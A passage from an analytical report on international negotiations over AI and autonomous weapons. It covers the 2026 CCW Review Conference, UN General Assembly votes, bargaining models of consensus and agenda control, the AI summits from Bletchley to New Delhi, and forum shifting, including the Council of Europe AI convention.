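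After that, the parties changed the group's mandate in small steps. In 2021 they told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's report (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they asked for elements of an instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted these and revised them from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiating from it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

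At the start of the experts' last session under this mandate, the chair warned delegates that the time available had "effectively run its course" (United Nations, 2026, transcript). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed. This was an achievement after a few governments had held up progress for years, but the text still did not settle whether any rules would be binding.

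A draft can also lose provisions as delegates seek agreement on it. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a text in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* ("Russia did not withdraw its objections"), which refers to the outlet's own report from late September. Many supporters of regulation see requiring such checks as the main purpose of a treaty.

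A government can also use consensus to hold up a meeting, because each conference must confirm its rules of procedure before it starts work. In November 2024 Russia would confirm them only if the parties restricted the participation of observers, according to Reaching Critical Will (2024). The parties carried on informally instead. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that the livestream stopped before delegates had discussed anything of substance. Both groups want a treaty and have little sympathy for Russia's position, but there is no doubt that the parties met informally.

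Strong actors do not always take the same side in such disputes. According to Reaching Critical Will, when Russia tried to exclude campaigners from a session in 2022, the United States was among the governments that defended their right to attend. The parties also had trouble finding a president a year before the 2026 Review Conference. The Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate one, which Reaching Critical Will (2025) linked to the difficulties of earlier meetings. Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, eventually took the post.

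### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. The experts' mandate had ended with their report, so the conference had to decide what came next. Governments disagreed about the legal force of a future instrument and how long to spend on it.

| Position | Legal force | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding | One year |
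| United States | Non-binding | Five years |
| Britain, France and Germany, with Japan, South Korea and Turkey | Non-binding | No common date reported |
| Russia | Against a mandate for a binding treaty | None reported |
| Text the conference adopted | Open; experts to recommend a form in 2028 | Two years |

*UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel, is the source for the American proposal. The position of Britain, France and Germany is less certain. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Guardian, lists them among the opponents of a new binding law but also reports that European countries and NATO members supported a protocol or were ready to support one. Europe was evidently divided, since Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states asking for a treaty.

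Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to the Reuters account in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference agreed to use "develop" in the final mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate", Thöni told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about applying existing humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

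The two sides conceded different things. Two years is much closer to the one year that the seven states wanted than to the five that Washington wanted. But the treaty's supporters got only the possibility of a binding rule, and the focus on existing law suits governments that think that law is already adequate. Because the experts must again work by consensus, any opponent can still block a treaty in 2028.

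The new mandate goes further than the one from 2021. The experts are now to elaborate an instrument, whereas the 2021 mandate, which also used the verb "elaborate", covered only "possible measures". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new one a mandate "to elaborate within two years", according to Anews. She also called it a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", as quoted in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible, because the first compares the outcome with earlier mandates and the second compares it with the treaty that most of the states wanted.

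It is hard to say which government decided the outcome. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the discussion, while the American delegation looked for a statement that everyone could accept. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report in Arab News, likewise attributes the weaker result to Russian opposition. But the Swissinfo extract in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, names the United States among those that opposed a negotiating mandate. Such uncertainty is common under consensus, because once one government objects, others that dislike the text need not reveal whether they would have blocked it themselves.

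Brazil and its allies could also have vetoed the weak mandate. But the old mandate had expired, so blocking the new one would have ended the experts' work, which would have hurt the treaty's supporters far more than its opponents. The veto therefore gave the supporters much less leverage. This is close to Steinberg's argument, although here the inequality came from how each side would fare without a decision and required no trade threats.

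Disputes over procedure also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention and its existing protocols, which Nakamitsu called "very unfortunate" at a time of growing conflict. Access for outsiders was again an issue. On the last day Egypt, which has signed the convention but is not a party, protested loudly at the exclusion of several non-party states from the negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots made a similar complaint about the exclusion of campaigners. Yet *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records that in January the experts' chair had consulted such observers separately about his draft. In a consensus body, a dispute over one part of the work can thus block another, because any party can make its consent to the agenda depend on who may attend.

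### The vote in the First Committee

A month earlier, the same subject had come before the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. In that committee, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, 5 opposed it and 9 abstained. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. AFP reported that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Leaving out abstentions, supporters cast 97 per cent of the votes.

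Earlier votes on the subject had similar margins:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The wording of the resolutions has become more demanding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) summarises the 2025 resolution as calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution itself, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), also affirmed that international law "applies in relation to autonomous weapons systems". In 2026 the sponsors asked for the negotiations themselves and lost almost no support.

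They did not have to weaken the text to satisfy the United States or Russia. In December 2024, the only three opponents were Belarus, North Korea and Russia, according to a United Nations press release. The later opposition of the United States probably reflects both a change of policy and the stronger wording. In November 2025 it had also joined Russia in opposing two resolutions on military AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The committee approved both, though 44 countries abstained on the one about AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

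Vote counts don't fully capture China's position. It abstained in October, yet the Guardian's account of the November conference lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described China's stance to AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As long as Russia and the United States oppose a binding treaty, China can express sympathy for one without deciding whether to accept its terms.

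### Strength against coverage

Majority voting can produce stronger texts than consensus, but the states that voted against them may not take part. The scale from the earlier example, where A is a strong actor and M is a group that wants strong rules, allows a rough comparison. Suppose a consensus body adopts a rule of 4, the most A will accept when it expects to do well alone, and everyone joins. Under majority voting, the body would instead adopt M's ideal of 8, and A would stay out.

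Each text's score is its strength multiplied by its coverage, the share of relevant capability held by participating states. The consensus text scores 4 × 1 = 4. If A holds a share *a* of the capability, the majority text scores 8 × (1 − *a*). The two scores are equal when *a* is one half, so the majority text scores higher only if A holds less than half.

| Share of capability outside the agreement | Score of the majority text (8) | Score of the consensus text (4) |
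|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 4 |

More generally, if consensus yields a rule of strength *c* and a majority vote yields one of strength *m*, the majority text scores higher when the outsiders' share is below 1 − *c*/*m*. If A got its ideal rule of 3 under consensus, the threshold would rise to 62.5 per cent. It rises much further if negotiations under consensus might fail. With a one-in-four chance of reaching a rule of 4, consensus has an expected score of 1, and the majority text scores higher as long as the outsiders' share is below 87.5 per cent.

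For autonomous weapons, that last calculation is the most relevant, because thirteen years of talks have produced no binding rule. For frontier AI, coverage is the larger problem, because the United States alone probably holds more than half of the computing power.

The measure is crude. The 163 votes should not be counted as 163 participants, because a government can vote for negotiations and later reject the treaty. The formula also treats outsiders' behaviour as fixed. They might follow some of the rules to avoid criticism or to keep working with allies, or they might exploit the restraint of participants, who could then relax their own rules in response.

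Halving a rule's coverage also doesn't always halve its value. If half the world's armies kept a person in control of every strike, many civilians would be safer even if the other half did not. But if a single badly controlled AI model could cause a worldwide disaster, a rule that left out one leading developer might prevent very little. The score also ignores verification and delay. A rule of 4 that inspectors can check may be worth more than an unchecked rule of 8. A modest rule now may be worth more than a strong one that arrives after armies have built their forces around autonomous weapons.

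### Procedure and power

The two texts of late 2026 differ much as institutionalists would expect. In the First Committee, where objectors could not block the text, most governments called for negotiations. In the CCW, where they could, the word disappeared. But the two decisions also had different legal effects. A First Committee text goes to the full Assembly, and even after the Assembly adopted it, no state would have to negotiate. A CCW mandate starts work that could end in a binding protocol. A government with doubts about a treaty could therefore support the resolution with little risk and still resist the mandate. Some of the difference in wording may come from this legal difference rather than from the voting rule.

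As realists can point out, the October majority did not lead the United States or Russia to accept binding negotiations in November, though a month is a short time in which to look for an effect. Washington did accept a process of two years instead of five, perhaps partly because the vote had left it in a small minority. But it may equally have seen little harm in a shorter process that it could still block at the end.

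A purely realist account also has difficulty explaining why the United States and Russia opposed a negotiating mandate. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so they could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join. Presumably they expected a treaty to affect them even if they stayed out, for example by making their weapons harder to defend in public or to sell to allies. Consensus protects them from that pressure as well as from legal obligation, which helps explain why campaigners object to it so strongly. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of its directors accusing some states of "weaponizing" the rule.

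The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have not banned another type of weapon since they prohibited blinding lasers in 1995. The Guardian's account that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years omits a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after wars. The consensus rule alone does not explain the lack of new bans, because the parties adopted the 1995 ban by consensus too. The states with the most to lose are no longer willing to let a text pass.

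The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, is a closer comparison because governments put the same text through both procedures. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty exists because its supporters could switch to a majority vote. But the three states that objected were not the leading exporters. The United States voted in favour, though it never ratified the treaty, and Russia and China abstained. The open opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons include both the United States and Russia, so a treaty adopted this way would start with a much larger gap in coverage.

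## Who drafts the text and sets the agenda

Agenda control is the power to decide which subjects negotiators discuss, which draft they start from and when they must decide on it. The AI summit series has no charter or voting rule, so the host government holds most of this power.

### The tools of agenda control

The broadest choice in setting an agenda is the meeting's subject. Britain called the 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. France called its own the AI Action Summit and gave it five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance (Council of the EU, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

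Invitations affect the agenda because guests raise the subjects they care about. Britain's summit had about 100 participants from 30 countries with relatively advanced AI, while France's had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The longer guest list made agreement harder but suited France's aim of attracting investment.

Small meetings let a host test ideas before most governments see them. For seven months before the Paris summit, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups looked for points of consensus on AI governance, according to its co-chairs (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). At least half of the countries that later signed the Paris statement were not in that group.

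Whoever writes the first draft decides what others have to argue about. A subject the drafter leaves out stays out unless some government works to add it. According to Worldcrunch, diplomats and experts usually work through the wording over several weeks and leave only a few bracketed passages for the summit.

A host can also leave other governments little time to review the text. EU governments discussed drafts of the Paris statement on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and received the final version on 4 February. They finished approving it two days later, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy voted in favour but put on record that it did not yet know enough about one initiative in the text to say whether it would join.

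### What a drafter can gain

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the standard model of a drafter's power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). A school board proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls to a level set by law. A board that wants to spend as much as possible proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to this fallback. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the board can get them to accept.

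The model applies to the earlier example of a strong actor, A, whose ideal rule is 3, and a group of states, M, whose ideal is 8. When A loses only 1 point without a rule, it accepts rules from 2 to 4. If M writes the text and A can only accept or reject it, M proposes 4, since A would reject 5. If A writes the text, it proposes 3, and M accepts because it would lose more with no rule.

| A's loss with no rule | Rule if A drafts | Rule if M drafts | What drafting is worth to M |
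|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

M gains one point from drafting for each point A would lose without a rule, until the rule reaches M's ideal of 8. Drafting, like the order of voting, matters only within the range of rules A would accept. That range is narrowest for an actor that expects to do well alone, such as the United States, so drafting gives the least advantage against it.

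In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer knows how much the other side will accept. Suppose instead that M is unsure whether A's limit is 4 or 6. If M proposes 4, A will accept in either case, and M loses four points. If M proposes 6, it loses two points if A accepts, but eight if A refuses and there is no rule. M should propose 6 only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above two-thirds. A can therefore get a weaker rule by seeming more willing to walk away than it is.

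The summits fit this model less closely for two reasons. Governments can usually ask for changes, which reduces the drafter's control over the text. The host can also publish the text with the signatures it has, so one refusal does not block it. The host then has to weigh the wording it wants against the number of governments that would refuse to sign.

### Why governments accept a powerful chair

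Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg argued in *The Power of the Chair* (2010) that governments give one of their number such influence as chair to solve three problems. Talks with many parties and proposals can stall if nobody sorts the agenda. Parties hide what they would concede, so they can miss a deal that all of them would accept. The group also needs someone to speak for it to outsiders. A chair can help with these problems by managing the agenda, brokering compromises and representing the group.

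Those tasks give the chair two advantages. Governments tell the chair in private what they conceal from each other, so in the example, a chair who learned A's true limit would know whether to write 4 or 6. The chair also controls procedure, such as when to hold a meeting and when to present a single compromise text. In 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT secretariat, put a complete draft agreement before the deadlocked Uruguay Round, and the final agreement was largely based on it.

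Tallberg found that chairs of negotiations in the European Union, the world trade system and UN environmental conferences used the advantages of their position to reach agreements that would otherwise have failed, and also to favour their own side. How freely they could do so depended on the decision rule and on how closely the parties could watch them. Andrew Moravcsik had argued earlier that governments negotiating European treaties mostly had enough information and ideas of their own, so those who tried to broker a deal seldom changed the result. His objection is strongest when the parties are few and well staffed, and weaker for a summit of 90 countries, many of which have only a handful of officials working on AI.

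A summit host has wider powers than most of the chairs Tallberg studied, because it also picks the guests and the subject. But its turn lasts only one meeting, and the next host can drop whatever it started.

### Four summits

| Summit | Host | Framing | Main wording on safety | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Risks from the most capable models | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
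| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Governments to identify thresholds for severe risk | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU. The US joined both, China neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Action, investment and the public interest | Benefits depend on "Trust and Safety" | 58 countries and two organisations on the list Canada published, including China but not the US or Britain |
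| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Access, development and impact | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | 90 countries and two organisations, including the US, Britain and China |

The Bletchley signatories recognised dangers from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. In Seoul, ministers went further and agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked*, which quotes both texts, points out that the Paris draft contained nothing about thresholds.

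This is the clearest effect of agenda control in the summit series. The governments in Seoul had given the next host an unfinished task, and France could drop it without winning a vote or persuading anyone. The French organisers also kept the subject off the main stage. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, experts presented emerging security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and met in a back room to discuss the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the Bletchley summit had started.

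A text can give frontier risk a smaller role without being weaker on every subject. John Tasioulas and two Oxford colleagues welcomed the Paris statement's attention to human rights, sustainability and work (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*). But its measures on those subjects were also light. For example, signatories supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

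### Paris and the American conditions

The Paris text was almost complete by 30 January 2025, ten days after Donald Trump took office. A leaked draft from that date matches the final statement nearly word for word. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a version dated 7 February that differs from the final statement in one sentence on governance. In that version, signatories said they had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the published statement, as in the January draft, they only take note of discussions in other forums.

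According to RUSI, The Times reported during the summit that Washington's conditions were that the statement not mention existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity), the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text, as the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it, left out only existential risk. It cites UN General Assembly resolutions and calls for "an international discussion on AI and environment". If the report is right, France either chose to lose the American signature rather than remove those references, or learned of the conditions too late. EU governments had approved their text four days before the summit opened.

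A strong actor can refuse a text that is weak on safety because it objects to something else in it. The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", but the statement imposed no regulation. The Times reported that the United States objected to "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI (Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reproduces the article). An official who attended the talks on the text instead attributed the refusal to its language about multilateralism, according to a Financial Times report that appears as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. None of these accounts suggests that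 the safety provisions were too strong.

A British government spokesman complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. That sounds like a wish for a stronger text, but a person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". A British source also told Reuters that the government had been unable to amend language it disliked, according to PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025). This is close to Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* summarises other reports that Britain saw little point in a declaration without the leading AI nation. Britain may have had more than one of these reasons, but the stated one fits poorly with its decision a year later to sign a text in New Delhi that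 contained even less on governance.

Accounts of the number of Paris signatories range from 57 to 64. Canada's list has 60, including 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* counts 63, with 61 countries and the same two organisations. Three late signatures would explain the gap, though some reports also confused the number of countries with the number of signatories. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed at Bletchley but are missing from Canada's list, so the US and Britain may not have been the only early supporters that did not sign in Paris.

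### New Delhi and the American signature

India obtained the American signature that France had failed to get. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. It applies the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" to both a charter on wider access to AI and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures", but the text does not contain the word "safety".

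The declaration omits several words to which Washington had reportedly objected in Paris. It does not mention the United Nations or call for AI to be "inclusive" or "sustainable". It promises respect for "national sovereignty". India met all the reported conditions in full except the environmental one, which it met only in part because the text refers to AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. The remedy it proposes is greater efficiency, which also saves companies money.

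Negotiators had settled the substance of the declaration before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, contains a text marked "revised" that is the same in substance as the final one. India held the declaration back for a day at the end of the summit to collect more signatures, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026).

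Reported totals differ because the number of signatories kept rising. India's technology minister counted more than 70 on 20 February. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported 86 countries when the text came out the next day, and the 88 in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* matches 86 countries plus two international organisations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives 91. The ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

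The Indian list has 32 more entries than Canada's list for Paris, but it omits Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, which signed in Paris. Their absence does not necessarily mean they objected.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told reporters that the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought it mattered that there were any commitments at all. Kak's inference is reasonable but incomplete, because Russia, Iran and China signed the same text and have little reason to please American companies. The declaration requires almost nothing of its signatories, so governments that agree on very little were willing to sign it.

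### The host, Washington or demand for access

People have offered three explanations for the shift away from safety: the hosts may have wanted it, they may have been trying to keep Washington on board, or most of the world may have cared more about getting access to AI. Separating what hosts left out of the texts from what they put in helps in assessing these explanations.

France's own priorities explain the omission of frontier risk at the Paris summit better than American pressure does. In November 2024, two months before Trump took office, France introduced the summit to other EU governments by pointing to the "huge" opportunities that AI offered, according to a note in the Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024). Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". France also gained from the new emphasis, as President Macron announced €109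 billion of private investment in French AI. He told the summit that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" by simplifying its rules, as DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports.

Some evidence suggests that the drafters accommodated Washington late in the process. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reports that on 4 February 2025 the drafts showed lower ambitions on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. The Trump administration disliked several of those subjects. But the same drafts gave the UN more prominence and the OECD less, the opposite of what Washington reportedly wanted. EU governments were also sending comments at the time, so the cuts may have come from them.

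The evidence that the host accommodated the United States is stronger for New Delhi, because the declaration left out the words that had caused trouble a year earlier. It is unclear whether India removed them for that reason. The Indian government pointed out that earlier summits, including Paris, had failed to reach consensus, and a host intent on collecting signatures would cut whatever any important government disliked. The day before the declaration came out, the United States and India also signed a bilateral statement promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", so India may not have needed persuading on many points.

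Demand for access explains the additions. Brookings attributes the turn towards spreading AI more widely to a fear in much of the world of being excluded by economic barriers or by systems that do not suit local needs. The charter and the commons respond to that fear. They also suited Washington, which used the summit to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models. But demand for access does not explain dropping testing or risk thresholds, since one declaration could contain both. Hosts also partly created the demand they then answered, because they invited more of the countries that wanted access.

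Drafting records could settle some of this. For Paris, the most useful documents would be the drafts of 14 and 21 January 2025, which fall on either side of Trump's inauguration, and the dates and wording of any American requests. Some relevant papers exist, since the register in the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Austria's comments and another draft, both dated 31 January. For New Delhi, the first draft matters most. India chose the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" if it was there before any government commented, and Washington chose it if it arrived with American comments. If developing countries asked for the charter on access, wider demand helped shape the outcome.

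Even a full set of drafts would not show all American influence, because a host that expects Washington to refuse certain words may never write them down. There would then be no record of an American request. Realists would call this the ordinary way power shapes a text. Only internal French or Indian papers could show that a host had left words out for this reason, and those papers are much less likely than drafts to become public.

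The summits also did not test whether the Trump administration would accept risk thresholds, the subject that matters most here. The administration refused a text over multilateralism and inclusion and accepted one that avoided them, but neither host asked it to agree to the thresholds that its predecessor had endorsed in Seoul. By the time of the New Delhi summit, nobody had established whether the United States would have signed a text that included thresholds but avoided the other two subjects.

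### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, the annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Safety is back among the stated aims, though "safe use" can mean many things besides limits on frontier models. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti told the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 that Switzerland also wants developing countries' participation to be a theme (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)).

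The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. It expects running costs of about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but must not gain undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Rösti also spoke of establishing stable processes for international dialogue on AI. If such processes outlasted the summit, the United Arab Emirates, which will host the next one in 2028, would find it harder to drop an unfinished task the way France dropped the thresholds.

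## How states choose between forums

A government that cannot get the text it wants from one body can move the negotiation to another whose members or procedures favour its position. This is called forum shifting. Governments that wanted to ban landmines did this in the 1990s. The consensus rule in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) prevented them from getting a ban there, so they negotiated a separate treaty and opened it for signature in Ottawa in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China.

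A forum's membership can change the result even if no one's preferences change. In the earlier example, when the strong actor A expects to do well alone, a consensus body that includes A can bargain only over rules from 3 to 4. If B and M negotiate without A, they bargain over rules from 4 to 8, because neither wants less than 4 and B accepts anything up to 8. The rule may be twice as strong, but A does not have to obey it. Majority voting has a similar effect because it removes A's veto, though A remains a member.

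A body's mandate limits what its members can discuss. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from the Council's work, so its AI convention could not have regulated weapons.

Weak states tend to look for forums where their numbers give them influence, while strong states prefer forums where their markets or technology give them influence, or where few of their opponents are members.

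### The case that fragmentation serves the powerful

As international bodies have multiplied, their responsibilities have come to overlap, which lawyers call fragmentation. Benvenisti and Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states promote fragmentation to preserve their dominance, though many scholars regard it as harmless or even as healthy competition. The paper describes four strategies, which it attributes above all to the United States: preferring many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, negotiating at one-off or infrequent meetings, giving international officials and judges as little independent authority as possible, and changing venue when the existing one becomes too responsive to weaker states.

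Narrow agreements hurt weaker states by preventing logrolling, the trading of votes across subjects. Suppose three groups with equal votes consider two proposals. Group P wants safety testing, group Q wants access to computing power, and the strong states want neither.

| Group | Gain from safety testing | Gain from access to computing | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Q | −1 | +5 | +4 |
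| Strong states | −2 | −2 | −4 |

If a separate body votes on each proposal, both proposals fail by two to one. In a single body, P and Q can promise to support each other's proposal, and both pass. But if the strong states have a veto, they will block the package too. Combining subjects helps weaker states only if a majority can decide, or if the package also contains something the strong states want.

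American policy on AI resembles parts of this description. Kratsios asked for rules to be set by use and sector, and the summits meet about once a year without a charter. But powerful states may make such choices for reasons other than holding weaker ones down. Benvenisti and Downs accept that the narrow institutions of the 1930s and 1940s were mostly an accident of history, since each dealt with a different problem and drew on specialists from a different ministry. Their evidence of strategy is that the great powers then did nothing to help bring the UN's specialised agencies under the coordination of its Economic and Social Council, as the UN Charter required. That shows they were content with fragmentation, but not that they planned it.

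The argument also has to account for weaker states that gain from having several forums. Benvenisti and Downs recognise that weaker states and international officials put up some resistance by linking agreements, strengthening tribunals and making meetings more regular, but they think this succeeds intermittently.

### Using one institution to challenge another

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe the same behaviour without assuming that it favours the strong. In their account, a coalition dissatisfied with an existing body either moves to another ("regime shifting") or builds a new one ("competitive regime creation"). They count this as contested multilateralism only if the second body's rules conflict with those of the first or significantly change them, so two bodies that merely work on the same subject do not qualify.

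A coalition dissatisfied with the rules first tries to change the existing body from within. If that fails and the coalition has no alternative forum, the existing rules survive. If it has an alternative and can credibly threaten to use it, the existing body will normally adjust to avoid losing authority. Open rivalry becomes possible when others do not believe the threat, or when a veto holder blocks the adjustment. Counting new forums therefore understates the effect of forum shifting, because a successful threat changes the existing body without creating a new one.

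Their main example of regime shifting by strong states is intellectual property. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection from the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote. Developing countries wanted lower standards for themselves. The United States and its allies moved the subject to the Uruguay Round of trade talks, where it became part of the take-it-or-leave-it package that Steinberg described. Developing countries accepted the move partly because they expected the talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods.

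In another case, judges forced the UN Security Council to change its procedure. The Council required governments to freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaida, and those people had no court in which to contest the listing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU law that applied the sanctions to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national. The next year, the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. Removing a name had required consensus in the Council's sanctions committee, but in 2011 the Council agreed that the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name would stand unless the committee overruled her by consensus. By 2013, 26 people had come off the list through this process, and only three requests had failed.

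Sweden had complained about the same sanctions in 2002 but could not change the system. The court succeeded because it could make the sanctions unenforceable in 27 countries. This is good evidence that a second forum can constrain even permanent members of the Security Council, provided it controls something they need.

Morse and Keohane do not claim to explain how often such challenges succeed. A later article, *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, argues that these challenges can increase cooperation in the long run. Creating a rival forum is costly, so it shows other governments that the founders are serious and may persuade them to compromise. By this argument, a new organisation with its own budget would be a stronger signal than another voluntary declaration.

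### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, began negotiating a treaty on AI in 2022. GPPi, a Berlin think tank that studied the talks, points out that countries outside Europe can join the organisation's conventions, so a regional body could set standards that apply beyond Europe. China did not take part, and Russia's membership had ended that March.

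Crowell's *Council of Europe's First Legally Binding International Treaty on AI* lists the participants as the 46 member states, 11 other states and 68 observers from companies, civil society and elsewhere. The United States was one of the 11. Like Canada and Japan, it had no vote, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. But the treaty would have had much less reach without the United States, and European governments wanted its support because the leading AI companies are American, as the National Law Review noted.

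The Council of Europe had planned from the start for non-members to join the convention. An earlier expert committee had recommended drafting the text so that other states sharing the Council's standards could accept it, according to CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*. CAIDP, which campaigns on AI policy, complains that non-members then played a decisive part in the talks.

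#### A closed drafting group

Civil society groups could attend the plenary sessions, but only potential signatories could join the drafting group, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. The news site Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for this restriction so that countries' positions would not become public. The American delegation also opposed publishing the first version of the treaty, the "zero draft".

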